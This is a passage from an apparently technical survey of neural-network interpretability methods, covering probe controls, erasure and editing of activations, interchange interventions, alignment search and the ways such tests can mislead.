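Researchers often subtract a baseline score from a probe's accuracy, such as the accuracy of a probe given only the word. Hewitt and colleagues show that a layer can score below this baseline even when it encodes exactly the information the baseline lacks. Suppose 80 words out of 100 have one possible part of speech, and the other 20 have two equally likely ones. The baseline probe gets 90 right on average. Suppose also that a layer encodes the correct label for the 20 ambiguous words and nothing about the rest. A probe on that layer gets those 20 right and perhaps 30 of the others by guessing the most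 common label, which puts it 40 points below the baseline.

Conditional probing gives the baseline B to both probes and measures

performance on [B, h] − performance on [B, 0],

where the zeros take the place of the activations. In the example, the first probe gets all 100 words right, so the layer adds 10 points.

In ELMo, subtracting the baseline gave the first contextual layer 0.20 bits of usable information about part of speech and the second layer 0.16. Conditional probing corrected these to 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent gap between the layers came from word-level information that the second had dropped. Similarly, most of the part-of-speech information lost in the later layers of RoBERTa, a twelve-layer transformer, was already available from the word.

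Conditional probing comes close to testing whether a network has computed a state, provided that the baseline covers the relevant input, which a single word vector does not. For example, "they" before "love" suggests that "love" is a verb, so a layer that merely copied the previous word alongside the current one would also improve on a single-word baseline.

### Networks that have learned nothing

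Another control is to replace the trained network with a random one while keeping the same probe and data. Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained recurrent network on ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe on it reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% on ELMo's first and second trained layers. The probe was barely more accurate on the second trained layer than on the random network, but its selectivity was much higher, at 31.4 compared with 20.6. Random layers tend to preserve the identities of words, which a probe can use to reach high accuracy.

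A layer with random weights can even compute new states in the sense used here. Suppose we feed the states of the two lamps, (a, b), into fifty ReLU neurons with random weights and biases. A linear readout of the fifty activations can almost certainly recover a XOR b, which no linear readout of the input could, even though the layer was never trained. Comparing a probe's accuracy with that of a probe on the raw input therefore tests whether the network computed the state. Testing whether training was responsible requires a comparison with an untrained network.

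*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using standard statistics, but without correcting for the many tests they ran, the researchers found parts of its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with a BERT model whose weights were random. They averaged its activations over each of 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple probe applied to these averages predicted better than chance whether a sentence was positive or negative.

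The analogy is loose. The salmon's brain had no information about the photographs, so that finding was false. A random BERT does carry information about which words are in a review, and words like "awful" reveal the sentiment. Sentiment was therefore decodable, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned to represent it. Méloux and colleagues also attribute the problem in AI to non-identifiability, meaning that many incompatible explanations fit the same activations. They consider this a deeper problem than a missing statistical correction.

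As a first safeguard, they propose running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights and comparing the results. For probes, this eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. They call it a very low bar, and I agree. Passing the test shows that the state is easier to read from the trained network than from random weights, but not which of several correlated states the network encodes. The test can also be too strict. A trained layer that has learned something about grammar may still score lower than a random layer because it has discarded word identities that the random layer keeps.

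### Which probes survive a change of coordinates

All these controls depend on which probes one allows, and so far the choice has been a matter of judgement. Lee and Kondor try to derive it from two requirements on the set V of functions that a probe may compute from the activations:

- **Stability.** If f(h) is in V, so is f(Mh + s), for every invertible matrix M and every shift s.
- **Shallowness.** V is a linear space of finite dimension. Sums and multiples of its members are also members, and a fixed number of coefficients specifies each one.

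They prove that if V contains anything besides zero, and its members are continuous, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree ℓ. The reason is easiest to see with a single activation x:

1. V contains f(x + t) for every shift t, so it also contains (f(x + t) − f(x))/t. In the limit of small t, it contains the derivative f′, and by repetition f″ and so on. (The finite dimension guarantees that these derivatives exist.)
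2. If V has N dimensions, f and its first N derivatives cannot all be linearly independent. Hence f solves a linear differential equation with constant coefficients, and must be a sum of terms of the form xᵏe^(λx). Complex values of λ give sines and cosines.
3. V is also stable under stretching. If e^(λx) appeared with λ other than zero, stretching would produce e^(2λx), e^(3λx) and so on, which are all linearly independent. They would not fit into N dimensions, so only polynomials remain.
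4. The finite dimension also limits the degree. Differentiating a polynomial of the highest degree ℓ again and again gives one of every lower degree, and together these generate all polynomials up to degree ℓ.

When there are several activations, a change of coordinates can also mix them. If V contains h₁², it therefore contains (h₁ + h₂)² and (h₁ − h₂)². Their difference is 4h₁h₂, so V also contains the product h₁h₂.

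Linear probes with a constant term are the case ℓ = 1. Probes of degree 2 can multiply two activations, which is enough to read the second lamp from network B. The number of coefficients grows quickly with the degree. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, a probe with one output has 1,001 coefficients at degree 1, 501,501 at degree 2 and about 168 million at degree 3.

The theorem gives a reason beyond habit to use linear probes, which are the smallest stable family that can detect anything. It also counts against probes limited to a few neurons or a few products. When Lee and Kondor changed the coordinates, full quadratic probes could reproduce their old scores, but sparse ones could not. Although the family is stable when the coordinates change, an individual probe still needs new weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a probe trained at one stage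 of a network's training performs worse when applied at another.

The theorem doesn't show that degree 1 is enough. On a task that required comparing two tokens, Lee and Kondor added a single product of two linear readouts to a linear probe, and its score on a measure of how well it ranked positive cases above negative ones rose by 17 to 20 percentage points. The theorem also isn't evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. The linear-head theorem, which motivates the affine group, covers only the last hidden layer.

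The theorem's result also depends heavily on how it defines "shallow". Probes with one hidden layer of ten neurons are stable under affine maps, because their first set of weights and biases can absorb any such change. The theorem excludes them only because the sum of two such probes may need twenty neurons, so they don't form a linear space. Lee and Kondor's quadratic probes with a limited number of products fail the same condition. The theorem therefore leaves open whether to use a small nonlinear probe, and selectivity or code length may be more informative on that question.

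### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Even with a sensible probe, it is hard to know what a score of 0.6 means. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing it with two reference points. The floor is the best R² that anyone could achieve from a set of simple inputs chosen in advance. The ceiling is the best R² from the full input, which no probe of the network can exceed, by the same argument that Pimentel and colleagues used. The gap between them is the headroom, and the probe recovers the share

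U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

When a probe predicts labels, accuracy can replace R². Wang and colleagues trained a probe on the language model Pythia-410M to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. The probe reached about 93% accuracy, but a baseline given only the last word before the verb reached 84.7%. The probe therefore recovered about 54% of the headroom between the baseline and 100%.

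When the headroom is close to zero, the score can't tell us whether the network inferred anything. Let Z be a hidden variable that the network has to infer, T the state that the probe predicts, O the simple inputs and X the rest of the input. Garg shows that the headroom can vanish in two ways:

- **T hardly depends on Z.** The floor then rises towards the ceiling. If changing Z by one unit changes T by at most L, the headroom is at most L² times the average variance of Z given O, divided by the variance of T.
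- **X reveals little about Z.** The ceiling then falls towards the floor. If T varies by at most M as Z varies, the headroom is at most M² times the information (in nats) that X adds about Z, divided by twice the variance of T.

Garg tested the method on small transformers that learned to do meta-analysis, which combines several studies of the same effect. Each study reports an estimate and its sampling variance σ². The true effects also differ between studies, with a variance τ² that is not among the network's inputs. The best combination weights each study by 1/(σ² + τ²). The probe's target was the logarithm of the total weight. The simple inputs were the sampling variances, and the spread of the estimates provided evidence about τ².

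Garg then moved the largest transformer to data in which sampling variance dominated:

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe's R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The raw score fell, but the ceiling fell even further, so the drop doesn't show that the representation got worse. Part of the drop came from the target depending less on τ² when σ² is larger. Raising τ² from 0 to 0.5 cuts a study's weight from 10 to 1.7 if σ² is 0.1, but only from 1 to 0.67 if σ² is 1. Noisier estimates also contain less information about τ², and this was the main cause, since the ceiling moved much more than the floor. Conditional probing alone would have misled us, because the gain from adding the activations fell from 0.58 to 0.31, even though the gain divided by the headroom stayed at 0.95.

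The network as a whole performed worse after the shift, even though the share stayed constant. Before the shift, its errors were within 3% of those of an ideal estimator that knows τ², but afterwards they were more than twice as large. Some of that gap was unavoidable because τ² had become harder to infer, but later layers may also have made poor use of the information in the representation.

The single-cell data show the reverse problem, in which very different scores mean nearly the same thing. The network scGPT was trained on measurements of gene activity in individual cells. Garg probed it for a gene's effective precision, which depends on how thoroughly each cell was sequenced (the sequencing depth) and on how much the gene's activity really varies between cells. The probe's R² was 0.81 on one data set and 0.57 on another. Sequencing depth alone reached 0.60 on the first and 0.13 on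 the second, so the probe recovered 57% and 52% of the headroom. To keep the ceiling from recomputing the target, Garg estimated the biological variation from one half of the cells and took the inputs from the other half.

Outside such controlled settings, the reference points are estimates. The recovered share comes out too high if the models used to estimate the floor miss a shortcut in the input, or if the ceiling is underestimated. The choice of simple inputs also matters, so Garg recommends fixing it before looking at the probe's score and reporting several nested baselines when no single one is obvious. The method requires only inputs, labels and scores, so Garg was able to reassess published claims about board games, places, truth and users.

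### What a controlled probe establishes

Suppose a linear probe predicts a state well on new data, does much worse on suitable control labels, and closes most of the gap between a demanding baseline and the best possible score. Then the state is linearly decodable, and the network has probably computed it, at least if the baseline accounts for what a simple readout of the whole input could achieve. If a probe trained on an untrained copy of the network does much worse, training is responsible.

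These controls do not show that the state is identified. If the two lamps in the data always agreed, a probe for the first lamp would predict the second equally well, and controls with random labels or random weights would not show which one the network encodes. To find out, one would have to test the probe in rooms where the lamps differ.

A successful probe also does not show that the network uses the state. Datta and colleagues asked language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families how many times a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was always one, two or three, and the models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Some nearly always answered "1". Yet linear probes could recover the correct count from the activations. A probe only reads activations, so its accuracy would have been the same if the rest of the network had ignored the count. To test whether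 the network uses the count, one has to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

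## Changing activations to test whether a state is used

Networks often carry information that their task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this by making a state useless during training and then probing for it. Their networks classified pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They trained some networks only on pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help in choosing an answer, and others on the same number of ordinary pairs.

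Probes then classified new sentences as past or present tense, where guessing gives 50%. For one architecture, they scored 82.8% on the past-tense networks and 82.9% on the others. Much of the tense information came from word vectors already trained on other text. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, both scores fell to about 63%.

The researchers selected sentences by tense automatically, so they probably included some present-tense ones by mistake. A second experiment avoided this problem. Networks had to judge whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a c at a random place in a random half of the strings. Probes still detected the c well above chance, though less well in smaller networks. Training may therefore remove useless information only when a network has little room for it. A state can also be idle in later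 layers, which merely pass it along after earlier layers have used it.

### Erasing a state

One test of use is to remove the state and see whether the network gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT's last hidden layer:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the state from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier reads, by projecting every activation vector onto the subspace where the classifier's weights give zero.
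3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until it does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered vectors to the rest of the network and measure how often it predicts the right word.

Removing directions from BERT's 768-entry vectors does damage regardless of what the directions encode, so a control removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT got 94% of words right, which was fairly easy because the words were visible in the input.

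| State | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after erasure | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 categories | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT evidently depended on part of speech, or on something removed along with it. Erasing the start of a phrase did not make BERT's predictions worse, even though it was easy to decode. The first row provides little evidence, because removing 738 directions leaves hardly anything in the representation.

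Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from erasure across six such properties. Six is too few to rule out a fairly strong correlation, so the phrase boundaries are better evidence that decodable information can go unused. BERT may still make some use of phrase boundaries. When the word was hidden, as it usually is in BERT's training, erasing the ends of phrases lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions.

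Erasing one property can also erase others that correlate with it. To check for this, the researchers gave the network the correct labels as extra input and retrained its output layer. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97%. This is only partly reassuring, because the labels also raised accuracy by three or four points when nothing had been erased.

The procedure also misses nonlinear encodings. Elazar and colleagues reason that if a probe can't find some information, the network can't use it, but that is true only if the probe is at least as capable as the rest of the network. In network B, an ordinary linear classifier learns nothing about the second lamp, so the procedure would stop before removing anything. A later layer could still compute that lamp's state and use it.

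### Removing a single direction

A more common test, which takes less work, removes only the direction that one probe uses. Yuhang Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained a new probe on the altered activations to check whether this removes the state. The networks tracked one of three states as they read a sequence: whether the number of 1s so far was odd (parity), the net result of a series of reorderings of three objects, or how many brackets were currently open. The five architectures were a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which updates a running state instead of using attention), and two older recurrent networks. Jiang tested 60 networks, with four training runs for each combination of state and architecture.

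In 58 of the 60, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's. Jiang explains this with a layer that stores a binary state y twice, as h = (y, y). Suppose the probe reads the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y perfectly from the second copy. If the later layers read the first copy, the network fails at its task although y is still available. If they read the second copy, the network's performance doesn't change, even though the later layers depend on y completely. Neither result shows whether the network could do the task without y.

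Removing the probe's direction reduced accuracy by close to a third on the bracket task, but by less than 5% on parity and reorderings. The large drop seems informative about use, because removing random directions with similar variance reduced accuracy by at most 0.4%. The network must have been using something along the probe's direction. A drop near zero is much weaker evidence that the state is unused, since the network may contain another copy of it.

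Jiang then removed directions one after another, up to 100 of the layer's 128. States that had seemed unused now appeared essential on parity and reorderings, where nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture lost between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance. Removing random directions reduced that accuracy by at most 4%.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the state in these tasks is also the label that the network has to output, and most of the erasures were in the last layer. If linear readouts can no longer find the label there, the output step has little information from which to produce it. The bracket task gives better evidence, because Jiang could erase the state in the first of the transformer's four layers. Removing 32 directions there eliminated 83% of the accuracy above chance, compared with 4% for random directions.

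Most of the erasures were also incomplete, as new probes still did better than chance when the budget ran out. One exception was a Mamba network trained on parity. After 23 directions were removed, a new probe scored 51.4%, but the network solved the task as well as before, so it didn't need a linear encoding of parity at that point in its computation. Perhaps the normalisation step that follows turned a difference in the vectors' lengths into one that a linear readout could detect.

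### Editing a state

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that removing a concept can reveal whether a network uses it but not how. Changing the concept's encoded value tests a more specific prediction. Suppose the claim is that a language model answers "two" because it encodes a letter count of 2. Changing the encoded count to 3 should then make it answer "three", and any other answer would count against the claim.

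For a linear probe with score s = w·h + c, the smallest edit that changes the score to s′ is

h′ = h + (s′ − s) w / ‖w‖².

With a nonlinear probe, one can instead change the activations in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the probability of the new label. In 2018 Giulianelli and colleagues did this with a probe for grammatical agreement, and their edits improved a language model's predictions. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) calls such gradient-based edits powerful but less controllable than its own method, which changes what the activations encode about relative clauses. Researchers have also edited the board positions encoded in game-playing networks.

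The main difficulty, which is behind Yao and colleagues' objection to using readout weights as displacements, is that moving activations along a probe's weights can also change unrelated quantities. Suppose a layer's two activations are (y + n, n), where n is unrelated to y. The perfect probe for y subtracts the second activation from the first, so w = (1, −1). To raise y by 1, the formula adds (0.5, −0.5). The probe's score rises by 1, but n falls by 0.5, so if the output changes, n may be the reason. Adding (1, 0) would have changed only y, but we can't learn that from the probe's weights.

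### Swapping states between inputs

In an interchange intervention, we run the network on a "base" input but replace part of its activations at some layer with those it produces on a real "source" input. To predict the result, we need a hypothesis about the algorithm that the network implements.

The standard example is hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, and the correct answer is true if (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄), so both pairs must match or both must differ. The obvious algorithm computes whether the left pair matches, computes the same for the right pair, and compares the results. Here is what happens if we swap the first of these variables:

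| | Objects | Left pair matches | Right pair matches | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A, A, A, B | Yes | No | False |
| Source | B, A, A, A | No | Yes | False |
| Base with the source's left variable | A, A, A, B | No | No | True |

The output should become true even though it was false for both inputs, so a network can't pass by copying the source's answer. But a rival algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object makes the same prediction, because replacing the base's first object with the source's B gives (B, A, A, B), in which neither pair matches. A different source, (B, B, A, A), distinguishes the two algorithms. Its left pair matches, as in the base, so the first algorithm predicts that the output stays false, while the rival still predicts true.

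If the network and the algorithm respond alike to every such swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Formally, for every input x and every permitted intervention i,

τ(Nᵢ(x)) = A_τ(i)(τ(x)),

where N is the network, A is the algorithm and τ translates the network's inputs, activations and interventions into the algorithm's terms. As in Li and colleagues' definition of a world model, two paths must lead to the same result. Real networks rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

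### Searching for the right coordinates

We still have to decide which part of the activations to swap. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes whether two binary inputs are both 1. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs true if their sum exceeds 1.8:

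| Input | First neuron | Second neuron | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

Suppose (0, 1) is the base and (1, 1) is the source. Swapping the first input should give (1, 1) and make the output true. But swapping the first neuron gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays false. If we instead undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate and rotate back, we get the correct output.

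Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by training. The rotation R is the alignment map, the function that re-expresses the activations so that parts of them can be matched to the algorithm's variables. The search works as follows:

1. Choose a layer and the number of rotated coordinates, k, to assign to the variable.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and multiply both activation vectors by R.
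3. Replace the first k coordinates of the base's vector with the source's.
4. Multiply by R⁻¹ and run the rest of the network.
5. Adjust R to reduce the loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the output the algorithm predicts for this swap.

Training repeats steps 2 to 5 over many pairs of inputs without changing the network's own weights. If the algorithm has two variables, each gets its own coordinates and can have its own source.

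Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a three-layer network that had learned hierarchical equality perfectly. They tried three algorithms, each of which also solves the task. These are the best accuracies they found, where chance is about 0.5:

| Variables in the algorithm | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Whether the left pair matches | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
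| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Without a rotation, the best group of neighbouring neurons in the first layer reached only 0.60 for the first algorithm. A search for the first object's identity within the coordinates assigned to the left pair scored no better than chance. The first layer therefore seems to make the equality of each pair available without keeping the identity of its members in the same coordinates. The scores come from the data used to fit the rotation, but overfitting is unlikely because a rotation of 16 neurons has 120 adjustable numbers and there were 640,000 training examples.

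In the second experiment, a version of BERT took two sentences that differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and predicted whether the first sentence implied the second. The proposed algorithm computes whether the first word implies the second, then reverses the answer if the sentences contain "not". In BERT's ninth layer, the accuracy was again 1.00. But when Geiger and colleagues searched inside the coordinates assigned to the relation between the words, they could swap the identity of a word with an accuracy of up to 0.98. Those coordinates apparently encoded the two words rather than the relation, which later layers could compute from the words.

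Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so perfect accuracy could not distinguish the two accounts. The network used the state in the predicted way, but the experiment did not identify that state. Overfitting is a more serious concern here because a rotation of 768 activations has about 295,000 adjustable numbers, and there were at most 24,000 training examples.

The researchers also checked the search on untrained networks. It could not raise accuracy above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was vastly larger than the input. A high score in a very wide layer may therefore be partly due to the search itself.

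### Sufficient, necessary, or true on average

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi and colleagues sort claims about networks into the three levels of Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. The lowest level is association, such as whether activations predict that a language model will refuse a request. The next is intervention, such as whether changing the activations changes how often it refuses. The highest is the counterfactual, such as whether a given change would have made the model refuse a particular harmful prompt that it complied with. Evidence from one level doesn't establish claims at the next.

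Probes provide evidence of association. The three tests in this section provide evidence about interventions, but they support different conclusions:

| Test | What success supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | On average, the network does worse without the removed directions | Whether the state or something correlated with it was needed |
| Editing along a probe direction | The edit is sufficient to shift the output, on average | Whether it changed only the intended state, and whether the network normally works this way |
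| Interchange intervention | The swap is sufficient to produce the algorithm's output, in a stated share of cases | Whether other parts of the network could do the same, and whether another algorithm fits equally well |

A layer's activations can be sufficient to restore a model's output even when no single direction in them is necessary. In a pretrained Mamba model, Jiang copied the activations at a late layer from a run on an intact input into a run on a corrupted one. This restored 97.5% of the difference in output on the parity task, even though removing any single direction from that layer had almost no effect. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing sufficiency by restoring a component in a corrupted run, and necessity by corrupting it in an intact run.

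An edit can also have one effect on average and the opposite effect on some prompts. If it causes refusal on 30 prompts out of 100 and prevents it on 10, the refusal rate still rises by 20 points. The average effect may also differ on other kinds of prompts.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic in one respect, because a network can process the same prompt twice, with and without an edit, whereas a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. It is harder to decide which edit gives the same run without the state. Setting the activations to zero, replacing them with their average and swapping in another input's values could give three different answers about whether the network uses the state.

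Joshi and colleagues checked whether 186 claims from 50 papers went beyond their evidence. About half could be read as stronger than the method allowed. That share depends partly on how they classified words. For example, they count "encodes" as a word that can imply a counterfactual claim, but many researchers use it to mean only that a state is decodable.

### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

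Each of these tests supports a causal claim only under certain assumptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists some of them. Erasure assumes that the intervention removed the whole concept. Jiang's new probes contradict this assumption for single directions. Swapping activations assumes that the swap doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway. Alignment search assumes that the training procedure found a real correspondence rather than creating one.

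Lin and Liu looked for such assumptions in ten well-known papers. None had a section devoted to them, but six discussed them in part. Five papers treated a measure of success, such as the size of an effect, as sufficient support for a causal claim, and three more did so with caveats. Only two clearly separated the measure from the claim, and both were mainly about how such methods fail. The alignment search paper was among the six with partial discussion and the three with caveats.

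These papers are a deliberate selection classified by one person, so the counts are not estimates for the whole field. A larger audit covered 30 papers, but its two coders saw little more than titles and abstracts. Its main result was that none of the 30 had a section on assumptions, which is weak evidence because an abstract can't show what sections a paper lacks. The coders also found that between 19 and 26 of the papers offered a measure of success in place of assumptions, depending on how the coders' disagreements are resolved. The case for stating assumptions doesn't depend on these numbers. In the BERT experiment, perfect accuracy had not identified the state, and readers could see this only because Geiger and colleagues tested a second account of the same coordinates.

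## Interventions that succeed for the wrong reason

Geiger and colleagues' search could only rotate a layer's activations before swapping part of them. The definition of causal abstraction allows an alignment map to be any invertible function, and this extra flexibility can be useful. In network B, for example, the activations determine the second lamp's state, but no rotation gives that lamp a coordinate of its own.

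But a flexible alignment map can make the test uninformative. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if a network and an algorithm solve the same task, then under fairly mild assumptions there is an alignment map under which they respond the same way to every swap.

### An alignment map that does the work itself

The theorem has five assumptions:

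1. The inputs are countable, as finite strings of text and digital images are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has at least one activation vector that makes the network choose it without a tie.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
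5. The network solves the task.

The swapped values must also come from runs on real inputs, as they do in practice.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see in a layer with two activations and an algorithm with one variable. If the inputs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the map can re-express the activations on input k as (k, k). The first coordinate stands for the algorithm's variable and the second is the spare. Each coordinate alone identifies the input and therefore determines the variable's value.

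Swapping the first coordinate from input 3 into a run on input 1 gives (3, 1). No input produces this pair, so we can still choose which activation vector it maps back to. We choose an unused vector that makes the network give the same answer the algorithm would give for input 1 if its variable had the value from input 3. By the third assumption and the continuity of the network, there is a whole region of suitable vectors. Since there are only countably many swaps, we can give each one a different unused vector, which keeps the map invertible.

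A map built this way is a lookup table for the algorithm's answers. The later layers only have to turn the chosen vector into an output, so a perfect score is no evidence of how the network solves the task.

The assumptions are plausible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding, and found no violations in their small networks. The third can fail when a model has a very large vocabulary, though this seems rare in practice. The fifth matters only when nothing is swapped, because the map and its inverse then cancel and the network produces its original output. Interchange intervention accuracy is measured only on swaps, so even a network that can't do the task might score well.

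### Untrained networks that pass the test

Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested whether training can find such maps, using neural networks that are invertible by design. They first studied a network with three layers of 16 neurons on the hierarchical equality task. With rotations, accuracy fell in the deeper layers, as it had for Geiger and colleagues. With a flexible map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer for both algorithms that compare the objects in a pair. Even when this network was untrained, the most flexible map reached more than 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

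The algorithm that stores the identity of the first object stayed near 50% with every map, although the network's activations seem to contain that identity. The researchers suspect that their maps were too small. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that training will find it.

A further experiment tested whether Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters could complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the two larger models learned the task, but flexible maps aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with untrained models of every size. The maps did slightly worse on the two smaller models after training.

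The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect both before and throughout training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance. Training therefore seems to make the variable easier to reach. Code length measures a similar kind of ease for probes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues say this pattern inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they can't formally justify the inference.

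The obvious reply is that a lookup table is an extreme case of overfitting. The theorem doesn't imply that a map fitted to some inputs will work on others. The main Pythia experiment tested the maps on new sentences that reused names from the fitting data. With new names, the maps could no longer align the untrained 410-million-parameter model, but the trained model still scored perfectly with a flexible map and fairly well with a linear one. The trained model must therefore have supplied something that did not depend on particular names.

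However, success on new inputs does not show which algorithm a trained network uses. In another experiment, networks were given three pairs of objects and had to answer "true" if the second pair matched and at least one of the others did too. One algorithm for this task computes "first and second pairs match" and "second and third pairs match", then checks whether either is true. Another computes "second pair matches" and "first or third pair matches", then checks whether both are true. Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained some networks to hold the first algorithm's variables in their second layer and others to hold the second algorithm's variables there.

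| Alignment map | Built-in algorithm | Other algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Perfect | About 75% or 65%, depending on which was built in |
| Flexible map | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |

The test inputs were new random vectors, so the flexible maps had not memorised them. The maps generalised well, but their results still didn't distinguish the algorithm the researchers had built in from one they hadn't.

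### Many explanations of one small network

Several explanations can fit the same network even without a learned map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two inputs. The network was small enough for them to list the possible explanations one by one.

Deleting neurons and connections in every possible combination left 85 sub-networks, called circuits, that still computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 interpretations in which every neuron was a logic gate consistent with its inputs, for a total of about 45,500.

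A few ambiguous neurons can produce such numbers. Suppose a neuron's activation is a + b, where a and b are each 0 or 1. The neuron is an OR gate if we count everything above 0.5 as "on", but an AND gate if we set the threshold at 1.5. When several neurons in a circuit allow such choices, the number of possible interpretations multiplies.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that matched its variables. They listed 56 formulas that compute XOR and tested two of them on this network. Both reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and there were 159 ways in total to match one or the other to the network's neurons.

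These totals overstate the disagreement, because the same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations. A network may compute a gate twice, just as the layer in Jiang's example stores a state twice, as (y, y). Both locations are then correct. The more serious finding is that two different algorithms passed the test perfectly.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. The numbers fell when a network had to compute up to four logic gates at once, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. Language models learn far more than four tasks, so they might have fewer interpretations relative to their size, but nobody can list them all to check. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

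The claim that a neuron represents "a or b" is not established when an equally successful explanation has it representing "a and b". Méloux and colleagues ask whether having several explanations matters to someone who only wants to predict or control a network, since that person could use any explanation that works. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

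### Dormant directions

Rotations passed the test with the three pairs of objects, but they can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, examined swaps along a single direction v of length 1. Such a swap changes the base's activations to

h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v.

Suppose the activations differ between base and source along one direction, but the later layers ignore it. Makelov and colleagues call this direction disconnected. A second direction is dormant, meaning that moving along it would change the output, but the base and source have the same value there. Swapping along either direction alone doesn't change the output. But if v lies halfway between them, the difference along the disconnected direction makes the swap move the activations along v, and therefore partly along the dormant direction. The output then changes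 as if v encoded the state.

Transformers have many disconnected directions in their MLP layers, which expand each vector, apply a nonlinear function and shrink the result. In the smallest version of GPT-2, each of these layers has 3,072 hidden neurons but outputs 768 numbers. Changing the hidden activations along at least 2,304 independent directions therefore has no effect on the layer's output.

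Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in the task with givers and recipients. Alignment search produced a direction in an MLP layer that appeared to encode the positions of the names, although an earlier analysis had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. The search also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, and this direction held up in further experiments. Makelov and colleagues argue that such illusions are less likely in the residual stream.

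Dormant directions may also explain why researchers can change a language model's answer about a fact, such as where the Eiffel Tower is, by editing the weights of one layer, even when the fact does not seem to be stored there. Makelov and colleagues show that a swap along one direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit, so an edit can succeed by activating a dormant direction.

The same arithmetic can be described another way. The halfway direction and the one at right angles to it both carry the state, but their opposite effects on the output normally cancel. Under this description, the search found a real encoding whose effect was hidden by the cancellation. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because their argument implies that such cancelling pairs would exist in almost every MLP layer between two components that communicate. Their judgement seems reasonable, but the swap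 alone can't show which description is right.

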